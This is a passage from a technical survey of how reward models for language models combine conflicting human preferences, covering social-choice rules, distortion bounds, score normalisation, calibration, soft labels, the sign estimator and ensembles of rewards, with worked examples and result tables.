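σ( (Lᵢ − τ) / γ ),

where the threshold τ separates the hardest people in the batch from the rest. A smaller γ makes the separation sharper. The main experiments use two people per batch, treat half of them as hard to fit, and set γ to 0.5. If the two losses are 0.9 and 0.5 and τ lies halfway between them, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40.

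The published formula sums each person's losses over their comparisons, so it can give someone more weight for making more comparisons, even if their choices are easier to predict. Someone with ten comparisons and an average loss of 0.5 has a total of 5, while someone with five comparisons and an average loss of 0.9 has a total of 4.5. The first person would get more weight even though the model predicts their choices better. Averaging each person's losses before computing the weights would avoid this.

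Removing the objective made little difference on PRISM. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over 20 splits.

| People tested | With the objective | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| In training, everyone | 64.8 ± 0.4 | 64.5 ± 0.5 |
| In training, worst 10% | 37.9 ± 1.3 | 37.5 ± 1.3 |
| New, everyone | 64.9 ± 0.4 | 64.5 ± 0.6 |
| New, worst 10% | 37.9 ± 0.8 | 37.2 ± 0.9 |

None of the differences exceeds one standard deviation. All four favour the objective, and an average over 20 splits is more precise than a single run, so the effect may be real for these annotators. But the splits reuse the same people, and the figures for the worst 10% may largely reflect chance.

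Stronger emphasis on the people who were hardest to fit did not help them. Cai and colleagues used batches of eight people and classed the top 10%, 20% or 50% by difficulty as hard to fit. Overall accuracy was highest at 50%. The worst-served people did about equally well at 20% and 50%. They did worse at 10%, where only about one person per batch counts as hard to fit, and that person may just have given a few unpredictable answers.

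Accuracy was also best with moderate smoothing, at γ = 0.5. Ignoring everyone below the threshold did worse, and a γ close to zero did worse still. The last result is odd, because a γ close to zero pushes the weights towards 0 and 1, which is nearly the same as ignoring everyone below the threshold. One possible cause is that the weights then change abruptly near the threshold, which would destabilise training if the gradient passes through them.

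Larger batches steadily lowered overall accuracy, but accuracy for the worst 10% rose as batches grew from two people to eight, then fell. Cai and colleagues suggest that a moderately large batch makes it easier to identify who is hard to fit, while a very large one makes optimisation harder. Their main setting of two people per batch therefore favours average accuracy over accuracy for the people the objective is meant to help.

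## Combining many people's preferences into one reward

The weights given to comparisons, people or groups affect whose preferences shape the reward, even if nobody has decided whose should count. Developers who have estimated what different people want can make that decision explicitly by choosing a rule for combining the estimates.

### Four rules for one population

The rules below use uᵢ(y) for person i's utility for response y, and p(x, y) for the share of choices between x and y that go to x.

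Average utility gives each response the score

ū(y) = E[ uᵢ(y) ],

where the expectation is over people. It counts everyone equally and takes account of how strongly they feel. *The Sign Estimator* defends it as a training target because maximising people's expected total utility requires knowing only ū. A positive multiple of ū is nearly as useful, since rescaling the reward has the same effect as changing the penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour.

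Borda count, which the pooled loss follows implicitly, scores each response by its average p(y, c) over the alternatives c in the data, and it needs only choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. The usual criticism is that it also favours bland responses. If developers reduce the answers on each pair to a majority vote before training, the rule becomes Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many others they beat.

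MaxMin chooses the distribution π over responses that is best for the worst-off group:

max over π of min over g of E[ u_g(y) ], with y drawn from π.

Gölz and colleagues describe MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), as a method of this kind. It clusters users, fits a reward to each cluster and optimises the lowest of these rewards. It does this because ordinary training may follow the majority and ignore everyone else. The group-robust loss described earlier improves the reward model's worst predictions, whereas MaxMin-RLHF raises the lowest utility that any group receives.

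Maximal lotteries choose a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in a vote:

max over π of min over π′ of E[ p(x, y) − p(y, x) ], with x drawn from π and y from π′.

Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards the maximal lottery, which can handle votes that no reward can represent. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three responses, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the model must therefore answer at random whenever no response has majority support against the others. Nash learning also produces a policy rather than a reward, so developers cannot use it to score new responses.

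The rules give different results even for the small population introduced earlier, in which half the people value X, Y and Z at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4.

| Rule | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | Y | Averages 5.0, against 4.5 for X and 4.0 for Z |
| Borda count, all pairs equally common | X | Wins 53.6% of its comparisons |
| MaxMin, one response only | Z | Gives the worse-off type 4, against 3 from X and 1 from Y |
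| MaxMin, random choice allowed | X 73%, Y 27% | Gives both types 4.64 |
| Maximal lotteries | Y | Narrowly beats both X and Z |

### The argument for weighted sums

Shirali and colleagues argue that a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant, is the only way of combining them that gives a well-defined problem. The argument has four premises:

1. The combined score of a response depends only on how much each type of person values that response.
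2. Choices determine each type's utilities only up to an added constant, which can differ between types.
3. The combined ranking must be the same whatever those constants are.
4. Responses are varied enough for the types' utilities to take any value in some interval, and the combining function is continuous or monotone.

Let f be the combining function, r₁ and r₂ the lists of the types' utilities for two responses, and c a list of constants. Shirali and colleagues infer from the premises that f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) depends only on r₂ − r₁. Choosing c = −r₁ then gives f(r) = f(0) + ψ(r), where ψ(r + s) = ψ(r) + ψ(s). The fourth premise then implies that ψ is a weighted sum of the types' utilities.

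The running example shows that MaxMin violates the third premise. We can set everyone's utility for B to zero or everyone's utility for A to zero, and both versions predict the same annotators' choices. In the first version, A is worth −1 to the majority and 3 to the minority, so MaxMin picks B. In the second, B is worth 1 to the majority and −3 to the minority, so MaxMin picks A.

The proof has a gap because it draws a conclusion about differences in score from a third premise that is only about rankings. For example, if f is the exponential of the sum of the utilities, adding constants to the utilities multiplies every score by the same factor. The ranking stays the same, but f is not a weighted sum. The gap matters little in practice, because this f ranks responses exactly as the plain sum does, and a language model trained with a penalty for changing its behaviour responds to differences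 in reward as well as to the ranking. The inference would be valid if the third premise required the trained model to be the same whatever constants are added.

A more serious objection is that the first premise excludes some reasonable rules. Borda count and maximal lotteries compare each response with others, and both are well defined because they depend only on choices. Shirali and colleagues accept this for Borda count, but say this dependence also makes it sensitive to which responses are sampled. Developers could also make MaxMin well defined by measuring each group's gain over the original model's typical answer, but the result would then depend on the choice of baseline.

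The argument also doesn't show that the weights should be equal. Shirali and colleagues prefer equal weights because unequal ones need a strong justification, but they say a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. They call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and add that in some cases people may not have a reward function at all.

### When consistency looks like intensity

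The second premise is that choices reveal the unit of each person's utility. This is true only if everyone has the same inverse temperature β. Otherwise, a reward fitted to one person's choices estimates βᵢ · uᵢ, and a plain average of fitted rewards gives more weight to people who answer decisively.

In the running example, the minority's fitted gap of 3 could mean that these people care three times as much as the majority, or that they care equally (a gap of 1) but answer three times as consistently (β = 3). In the second case, the average gap is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4, and B should win. Repeated comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases, since they only measure the product of the gap and β more precisely. Aiyer and Shao avoid the problem by assuming one known β for everyone, as do Gölz and colleagues. If each type's β could take any value, a weighted sum would have a stable ranking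 only if it gave all the weight to one type.

Asking for ratings doesn't remove the problem either. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a correction for each rater, notes that some people use a wide range of a 0 to 100 scale, some use a narrow range, and some start from a different baseline. A model fitted to the pooled ratings describes an average rater, who may not resemble any of the actual raters.

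Developers can put people's scores on a common scale before averaging them. One method gives each person's favourite response a score of 1 and their least favourite 0. Another subtracts the person's mean score for the prompt and divides by the standard deviation, as *DARC* (2026) does to combine several reward models. To evaluate edited images, *ReasonEdit* (2026) converts each score to a percentile among that annotator's own scores, then averages the percentiles and maps them onto a normal distribution.

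To compare these methods, suppose we add a response C to the running example. The majority value it four units less than B, and the minority value it the same as B. The table gives A's average score minus B's. Only the signs can be compared across rows, and the percentile row leaves out the final mapping.

| Method | A and B only | With C added |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | +0.20 | +0.20 |
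| Best response 1, worst 0 | −0.40 | +0.13 |
| Mean and standard deviation | −0.57 | +0.18 |
| Percentiles | −0.20 | −0.08 |

With only two responses, each normalisation turns a person's scores into a single vote, and B wins by 70% to 30%. Adding C changes the winner under two of the methods, although C has no chance of winning. The majority dislike C, which widens their range of scores, so normalising shrinks the gap between their scores for B and A. Normalised averages can therefore depend on which responses developers include, as Borda count does.

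Normalising within each prompt also gives people who barely care about a question as much influence as those who care a lot. If a person's fitted reward is nearly flat, normalising magnifies small estimation errors until they count as much as a strong preference. Using a single scale for each person, calculated over many prompts, would preserve which questions matter most to that person. But it still assumes that everyone has equally strong preferences overall, which we cannot confirm from their choices.

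### How much average utility a rule can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure a rule by its distortion. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, then divide the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve by the average utility that the rule achieves with unlimited people. The distortion is this ratio in the worst possible population, so a perfect rule scores 1. Several of their bounds involve the factor

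D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between zero and the largest possible utility gap. It measures how much the curve flattens over that range.

| β | Chance of choosing a worthless response over a perfect one | D(β) | D(β)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 4.6 | 1.0% | 2.34 | 5.50 |

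Nash learning has a distortion of exactly D(β), and the proof is short. A maximal lottery π at least ties in a vote against every other allowed distribution, including the one with the highest average utility, π*. Its expected win rate against π* is therefore at least one half. Drawing straight lines above the logistic curve shows that

win rate − ½ ≤ β · ( ¼ · ū(π) − ℓ · ū(π*) ), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½) / β.

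The right-hand side cannot be negative, so ū(π*) / ū(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(β).

Standard reward-model training does worse than Nash learning. If the language model may change without limit, it learns to give the Borda winner. The distortion is then at most D(β)², and for large β it is at least about β, twice the figure for Nash learning. If there is a limit on how far the model may move from its original behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. If the pairs shown to annotators are correlated, the distortion is unbounded.

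The exponential case needs three responses, A, B and C. Most people like C best, value A slightly and do not value B, while a tiny minority value only B. Nearly all comparisons in the data involve C, and almost everyone prefers C to either alternative. The minority's choices of B over C can then outweigh A's slight advantage, so the fitted reward ranks B above A. If the original model almost never produces C, training cannot make C common within the limit, so it moves the model from A to B. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens if the responses in the data come from the same model that developers then train.

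No rule can guarantee less than D(β) when each person makes one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population in which a small minority give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. Everyone else gives the special response 0 and all others a tiny utility ε. With β = 3 and ε = 0.01, a minority of 1.6% is just large enough to make every vote a tie. The special response then has 1.66 times the average utility of any other, but no rule can identify it from the votes.

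Several answers per person could reveal the minority, because the same people would keep choosing the special response. But the bound still holds for any rule, including Borda count and maximal lotteries, that gives a Condorcet loser (a response that loses a majority vote against every other response) a probability of at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses. Gölz and colleagues make the minority slightly smaller, so that the special response narrowly loses every vote and these rules can rarely choose it.

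This second bound comes from the rule rather than from a lack of information. In the running example, A has the higher average utility but is a Condorcet loser because it loses its only head-to-head vote. The harmonic estimator ranks A first once each person has answered eight times, which no rule that avoids Condorcet losers can do. Developers who want to maximise average utility must sometimes choose a response that loses every head-to-head vote.

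Distortion can be low for the whole population but high for one group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, achieve the D(β) bound for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap and each person makes only one comparison. Their method gives different groups different distributions over responses, so it works only when a user's groups are known. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the model is allowed to always give it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

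### Two ways to train on the average

Shirali and colleagues describe two ways to train a model on average utility. The first fits a reward for each type of person, averages the rewards, uses the average to relabel the comparisons, and then trains on the new labels with an ordinary loss. If each label is drawn at random, with probability σ(average gap) of choosing A, the relabelled data follow a single Bradley–Terry model, and the pooled loss recovers the average. In the running example, A would win 55.0% of the new labels instead of 47.4%. Always choosing the response with the higher average would preserve the order of A and B but lose the size of the gap.

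Relabelling uses every comparison, including those on which people disagree. It requires extra training and memory for each type, and it works only as well as the personal rewards do. Any errors in the scale of those rewards pass directly into the labels.

The second way needs no personal rewards. One member of each type judges every pair, and training keeps only the pairs on which all of them agree. With K equally common types, the odds that everyone picks A rather than B are the product of the types' separate odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this product is e raised to the sum of their utility gaps, or K times the average gap. The loss for a pair on which everyone chose y⁺ is therefore

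− log σ( K · ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ),

and pairs with any disagreement contribute nothing.

Suppose the two types in the running example were equally common, so that the average gap was 1. Both would pick A 25.6% of the time, and both would pick B 3.5% of the time. A would then win 88.1% of the unanimous pairs, which gives log odds of 2, twice the average gap. The method discards the 71% of pairs on which the two types disagree. To represent the actual shares of 70% and 30%, a developer would need seven people from the majority and three from the minority to judge each pair, and all ten would agree on only about one pair in 10,000.

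Shirali and colleagues tested this loss in their simulation of three types with conflicting tastes in length. Compared with the pooled loss, it raised the reward model's agreement with the true average utility from 89.6% to 93.9% of test pairs. For language models trained by DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the simulation lost no pairs to disagreement, because it redrew the three types' answers to each pair until they agreed. Real annotators would not keep answering until they agreed. The unanimous labels were also less noisy than single answers, which may account for part of the gain.

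Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss can both recover the average and learn from disagreement if there are more than three types, each type answers once per pair, and the loss is a sum over pairs that depends on the responses only through the model's probabilities for them. For such a loss to recover the average, the gradients from all possible patterns of answers must cancel out at the correct average gap, whatever the individual types prefer. Suppose all but two types are almost certain of their answers, and those nearly certain types disagree among themselves. Only four patterns then have non-negligible probability, one for each combination of answers from the two uncertain types. Their gradients cancel for every possible pair of preferences those two types could have only if all four gradients are zero. The same reasoning shows that the gradient must be zero for every pattern that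 is not unanimous. The result does not apply to relabelling, which learns each type's reward separately before combining them.

### When the reward overrules everyone

If everyone values A more than B, a combined reward should rank A higher. Minimizing the pooled loss ranks A higher when the reward model can give each response any score and every response is compared against alternatives from the same distribution, because A then has a higher win rate than B against every alternative. Real reward models compute scores from shared features, and this restriction can make them rank B higher.

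Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that a fitted reward can contradict a preference even when there is only one annotator. In the example, three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1), and the annotator weights the two features at 0.5 and 1. The annotator therefore values the responses at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and prefers the third to the second. A linear reward is then fitted to all three comparisons, with the length of its weight vector limited to 1. The best weights are about 0.998 and 0.055, which give the third response a score of −0.094 and put it below the second. The first response differs from the other two by far more than they differ from each other, so the fit uses almost all of the permitted length to get the two comparisons involving the first response right.

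Without the limit, larger weights would fit all three comparisons. But disagreement among annotators has a similar effect to a limit, because the loss penalises a large score difference in either direction on the disputed pairs. This keeps the weights small, and the model can then misrank pairs on which everyone agrees. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that such failures can also occur with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and with neural networks that have one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. These are worst-case results and do not show how often a large reward model contradicts a unanimous preference.

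They propose changing the data. For linear rewards, under suitable assumptions, the violation disappears if the differences between the two responses' features have equal length and point in all directions equally often. Even then, the reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking. Dong and colleagues say the earlier work fixed both problems, but in the current version of their paper, Hollender and Kraiczy claim to fix only the first. Real responses will rarely meet these conditions exactly, but developers could get closer by selecting or reweighting pairs.

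Giving a reward model more detailed features does not remove conflict between annotators. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into two parts, one from differences between responses that its features miss and one from votes that no single reward can fit. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they reveal more circular votes. On three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest with a moderate number of features. Richer features cannot worsen the best possible fit, since a model could always ignore the additional ones. Where the total rises, the cause must be restrictions on the reward or how training uses the features.

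### A jury of reward models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) chooses each answer by a vote among personal reward models instead of using a single reward. Training first fits shared reward functions and personal weights, as in LoRe, but allows negative weights. For each request, the language model writes several varied answers. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees.

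The jury counts only rankings, so nobody gains influence by having a reward with a larger scale, but strong preferences also count no more than weak ones. In the running example, 70% of jurors would always rank B first, so A's share of the vote would fall from 47.4% to 30%.

Freedman's main voting rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to each juror's next choice. The rule suits language models because they often produce near-copies of the same answer. Suppose 30% of jurors prefer answer A and 70% prefer answer B, and the model writes one version of A and three of B. If B's supporters divide their first choices evenly, each version of B gets about 23% of the vote, and A wins a plurality vote with 30%. Under instant-runoff voting, supporters of each eliminated version of B move to another, and B wins with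 70%. Freedman also compares the rule with Copeland's method, Borda count and plurality voting, and finds that the voting rule and the jury's make-up can both change the outcome substantially.

The design also lets developers update the jury as values change. They ask new participants a small selection of the original questions and fit only those people's weights, leaving the common reward functions fixed. This takes far less data and computation than retraining, but it can represent new values only as combinations of the old reward functions. The demonstration used simulated annotators with moral outlooks meant to represent the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, so it does not test how well a jury of reward models would represent real people.

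## Accuracy against calibration in the choice of loss

A reward that ranks responses correctly by average utility can still predict people's choices badly. When people disagree, a developer may have to choose whether a single reward should rank responses correctly or predict choices well.

### Calibration for one person and for the population

A reward model is calibrated for the population if its predicted probabilities match how often people drawn at random make each choice, and for one person if they match how often that person does. A model calibrated for every person is also calibrated for the population, but the reverse need not hold.

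The table compares three models on the running example. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of A and the actual choice, which counts as 1 for A and 0 for B. A lower score is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

| Scores come from | Predicted chance of A, majority | Predicted chance of A, minority | Average prediction | Accuracy | Brier score |
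|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled loss (A 0.104 below B) | 47.4% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 52.6% | 0.249 |
| Average utility (A 0.2 above B) | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.255 |
| Each person's own utilities | 26.9% | 95.3% | 47.4% | 79.8% | 0.151 |

The pooled model is perfectly calibrated for the population, but its prediction is 20 percentage points too high for the majority and 48 too low for the minority. No single score gap can both match the 47.4% share and represent average utility, because matching the share requires a negative gap and representing average utility requires a positive one. A developer who chose between the first two models by accuracy or Brier score would reject the one that ranks A and B correctly by average utility.

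Estimating utilities separately for each annotator removes the conflict, but it requires annotator identifiers. A developer can then use the average of the predicted probabilities (47.4%) for prediction and the average utility gap (0.2) for training.

Calibration alone is a weak test. When the order of the two responses is random, a model that always predicts 50% is calibrated but useless. The Brier score and cross-entropy are better measures because they also reward a model for distinguishing between pairs.

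Calibration to a population also depends on which annotators count as the population. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the two crowdworkers and two screened experts who judged each pair in MultiPref. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs, yet their votes ranked six language models identically. With ten models, disagreement of the same size would change the ranking with probability 0.86. A reward model calibrated to one group can therefore be miscalibrated for the other, even if both groups rank a small set of models the same way.

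### What each loss recovers

The gap g is A's score minus B's. The table gives the loss when an annotator picks A, and the gap that minimises the expected loss in the running example.

| Loss | Formula when the choice is A | Best gap for a 47.4% share | What the gap reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log σ(g) | −0.104 | The vote share |
| Squared error | (1 − σ(g))² | −0.104 | The vote share |
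| Hinge | max(0, 1 − g) | −1 | Which response won |
| Zero-one | 1 if g < 0, otherwise 0 | Any negative gap | Which response won |

If A's share fell to 10%, the best gap would move to −2.20 under cross-entropy or squared error, but would stay at −1 under the hinge loss.

With several responses, the scores that suit one pair constrain the scores for others, so different losses can produce different rankings. In the earlier population with responses X, Y and Z, Y narrowly beats X, and both beat Z. When all pairs are equally common, cross-entropy and squared error rank X first, because X beats Z by more than Y does. The hinge loss gives X and Y the same score, one unit above Z. Only the zero-one loss ranks them Y, X, Z, which matches the majority on every pair and the order of average utility. Changing how often Z appears would not alter this order, but it could reverse X and Y under the pooled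 loss.

The hinge loss often replaces the zero-one loss because it is much easier to minimise. *The Sign Estimator* warns that the usual justification for this substitution assumes a model that can fit the choice probabilities, which a single reward often cannot do when people disagree.

The losses also respond differently to annotator mistakes. Suppose the reward model scores A above B and an annotator picks B, perhaps by misclicking. The table gives the loss and, in brackets, the size of its derivative with respect to the score gap, which determines how strongly the answer changes the scores.

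| A's lead | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Hinge | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 (0.73) | 0.53 (0.29) | 2 (1) | 1 (0) |
| 4 | 4.02 (0.98) | 0.96 (0.03) | 5 (1) | 1 (0) |
| 10 | 10.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (0.0001) | 11 (1) | 1 (0) |

A misclick on an obvious pair has nearly the largest possible effect under cross-entropy and almost none under squared error. But if the annotator is right and the model is confidently wrong, squared error hardly corrects the model. The zero-one loss has no slope, so gradient descent cannot use it directly.

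Random label errors spread over all the data affect cross-entropy and squared error equally, as long as the model can fit the share of annotators who prefer each response in every pair. If 5% of labels are reversed, a response that should win 95.3% of the time wins 90.7%, and its estimated lead falls from 3 to 2.28. The winner of each pair stays the same, so minimising the zero-one loss gives the same ranking as before. When annotators are unanimous, cross-entropy and squared error keep falling however large the lead grows, while the hinge loss stops falling once the lead reaches 1.

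### Soft labels and majority votes

When several people judge the same pair, a soft label s records the share who preferred A. The cross-entropy loss becomes

L = − s · log σ(g) − (1 − s) · log σ(−g).

The cross-entropy loss on a soft label is exactly the average of the annotators' individual losses, so a soft label contains the same information as anonymous individual votes. A majority vote discards the size of the majority. *Diverging Preferences* found that most disagreements in the datasets it examined came from unclear tasks or differing tastes in style rather than simple noise, which is a reason to keep that information.

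Soft labels from a few people are imprecise. With four annotators in the running example, the label has a variance of 0.062, so even a model that predicts exactly 47.4% has an expected squared error of 0.062 against the label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves that this noise adds the same amount to every model's expected error. Developers can therefore use soft labels to compare models, but the error does not measure how far a model's predictions are from the truth.

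Annotators can also express degrees of preference. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, note that the Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the rest. They prove that any scale of labels leads to the same expected loss if the labels average to the population's vote share. They also prove that finer labels reduce the error from limited data. If everyone in the running example reported their own probability of choosing A, the average would still be 47.4%, but 39 reports would estimate it as precisely as 100 votes.

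The condition is hard to meet in practice. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. People may overestimate how many others share their tastes, which would bias the labels. In experiments, finer labels gave higher accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, and including some ties also helped. Even ideal labels of this kind only make the estimate of the 47.4% share more precise, so they do not show that average utility favours A.

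An early attempt to represent disagreement used neither soft labels nor extra human votes. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked a Llama 3 model for ten votes on each training pair. From these they computed a margin m, which is 0 for a five–five split and 1 for a unanimous vote, and trained a reward model with the loss

L = − log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m ).

To test the model, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response in 150 pairs. For the 106 pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers, the margin raised the correlation between predictions and these estimates from 0.572 to 0.626 and reduced the average error from 26.3 to 23.4 percentage points. For the 44 pairs whose prompts had one correct answer, the correlation changed little (0.802 to 0.799).

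Each correlation for the first group has a standard error of about 0.06, so the evidence for an improvement is weak. The margin also distorts the predicted probabilities. If people and the synthetic votes both split eight to two, the margin is 0.6 and the expected loss is lowest at a predicted share of 86% instead of 80%. The margin does not raise the predicted share for contested pairs, so the method separates them more clearly from agreed pairs but overstates the agreement.

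Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, later compared soft labels with majority votes directly by training ordinary reward models on each and testing them on two benchmarks. RewardBench mostly contains pairs with a clearly better response, while PPE-P contains votes by Arena visitors. The table gives results for a language model with three billion parameters.

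| Training data and labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier score | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, soft | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, soft | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

On PPE-P, soft labels did better on both measures. Three of the four models picked the winner more often than chance but were too confident. Their Brier scores were above 0.25, so a constant prediction of 50% would have been better calibrated to these votes. Dividing all the scores by a constant would reduce the overconfidence without changing accuracy, so developers could close part of the calibration gap after training. The exception in the table is MultiPref on RewardBench, where majority labels did better on both measures, perhaps because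 confident predictions score better when one response is clearly superior.

A developer cannot tell from a soft label alone how to handle disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues simulated three cases with the same vote shares. In the first, the disagreement was mostly noise, which a developer should average away. In the second, people had stable differences that called for personalisation. In the third, many people had no preference but had to choose, so the developer should ask for more information. A rule that used only anonymous votes did little better than guessing among the three cases. Only repeated answers combined with an option to abstain reliably separated them all.

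### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* uses a classification loss to rank responses by average utility without annotator identifiers. The loss is

L = − Σ sign( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

which falls by 1 for every comparison the reward orders correctly and rises by 1 for every comparison it gets wrong. Minimising it is the same as minimising the number of errors.

The method assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. For any pair, someone whose gap is e above the average gap m is then exactly as common as someone whose gap is e below it. Suppose m is positive. The chances that these two people pick the better response add up to

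σ(m + e) + σ(m − e) > σ(e) + σ(−e) = 1,

so together they favour it more than half the time. Since the whole population consists of such pairs of people, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility. Scores equal to average utility therefore agree with the majority on every pair, and no other scores can make fewer errors.

The pooled loss can fail even when this assumption holds. In one example from the paper, a response's utility depends on two features. Half the people weight the features at 2 and −1, and the other half at 0 and 1, so the average weights are 1 and 0. If the differences in features between responses follow a standard normal distribution, the pooled loss converges to weights that point 13 degrees away from the average. This happens because the first group has stronger preferences, and the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger, which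 reduces that group's influence.

Minimising the number of errors exactly is computationally hard, so the method replaces sign(t) with the smooth function 2σ(λt) − 1, which approaches sign(t) as λ grows, and adjusts λ during training. The guaranteed error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for most estimators.

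The main experiment used 200 "digital twins", language-model personas based on real people's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer each response in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a utility function with 2,880 weights to each persona and used these functions to generate choices. The table compares the estimated rewards with the true average utility at increasing levels of difference between personas.

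| Spread of the weights relative to their average | Angle from the true weights: pooled loss | Angle: sign estimator | Pairs in the wrong order: pooled loss | Pairs in the wrong order: sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 63° | 42° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 1.18 | 66° | 43° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 1.67 | 71° | 47° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 2.05 | 74° | 50° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The sign estimator did better throughout, even though the personas did not satisfy the paper's assumptions. But making the personas more than three times as varied added only 11 degrees to the pooled loss's error, so much of the 63 degrees may come from something other than disagreement, such as the difficulty of estimating 2,880 weights. The sign estimator may have reduced that error too.

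*The Sign Estimator* also tests an expectation–maximisation method that uses annotator identifiers, with five comparisons per person. This method beat the pooled loss with two groups but got worse with three or five, and the sign estimator beat every version. Five comparisons per person are few for sorting people into groups, so the result does not show that identifiers are useless. According to its summary, the paper's 2026 conference version adds tests on real human feedback, in which the sign estimator again predicted preferences better than the standard loss and several methods that model user groups.

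The symmetry assumption fails in the running example because the minority lies more than twice as far from the average as the majority. B wins 52.6% of the votes, so the sign estimator ranks B first, although average utility favours A. An appendix to the paper shows how the standard loss fails on a similar population, with a mild majority and a minority who feel strongly the other way. The sign estimator makes the same mistake on that population.

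The assumption holds in the population with X, Y and Z, because any two equally common types are equally far from their average. The sign estimator therefore suits roughly balanced disagreements. It cannot help a small group with strong preferences, because it counts votes, and an anonymous vote doesn't show how strongly the voter feels.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues get that missing information from response times, which were used earlier to adapt a reward to one person. They show that, under a standard model of decision-making, anonymous choices and their response times are enough to identify the population's average preference. Reading time remains a problem for long chatbot answers, however.

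### An ensemble that splits as annotators do

Instead of choosing one compromise, a developer can train several rewards and let them disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* calls such an ensemble pairwise calibrated if the weighted share of its rewards that prefer a response equals the share of annotators who do. The calibration error is

E[ ( Σₖ αₖ · 1[ rₖ(x, y) > rₖ(x, y′) ] − p(y, y′) )² ],

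where αₖ is the weight of reward k and the indicator 1[…] is 1 if that reward prefers y. In the running example, one reward that prefers A, with weight 0.474, and one that prefers B, with weight 0.526, bring the error to zero.

An ensemble can also match votes that no single reward can represent. In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Three equally weighted rewards that rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB reproduce these votes exactly. A single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the same votes gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

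A small ensemble is enough for an approximate match. If we draw k annotators at random and use their preferences as the rewards, the expected error on each pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). An ensemble with an error of at most 0.01 therefore needs no more than 25 rewards. This argument shows that such an ensemble exists, but finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt. The researchers use a step-by-step approximation instead:

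1. Train the first reward on the soft labels with squared error.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's current prediction from the soft label to get a residual.
3. Train the next reward so that σ of its score gap is as close as possible to the residual.
4. Refit all the weights, then return to step 2.

Applied as written, the published formula gives different results depending on which response comes first in the data. If A comes first in the running example, the soft label is 0.474 and the first reward ranks B higher. The ensemble then predicts 0, so the residual is again 0.474 and the second reward also ranks B higher. If B comes first, the residual is −0.474 and the second reward correctly ranks A higher. Including every pair in both orders would solve the problem.

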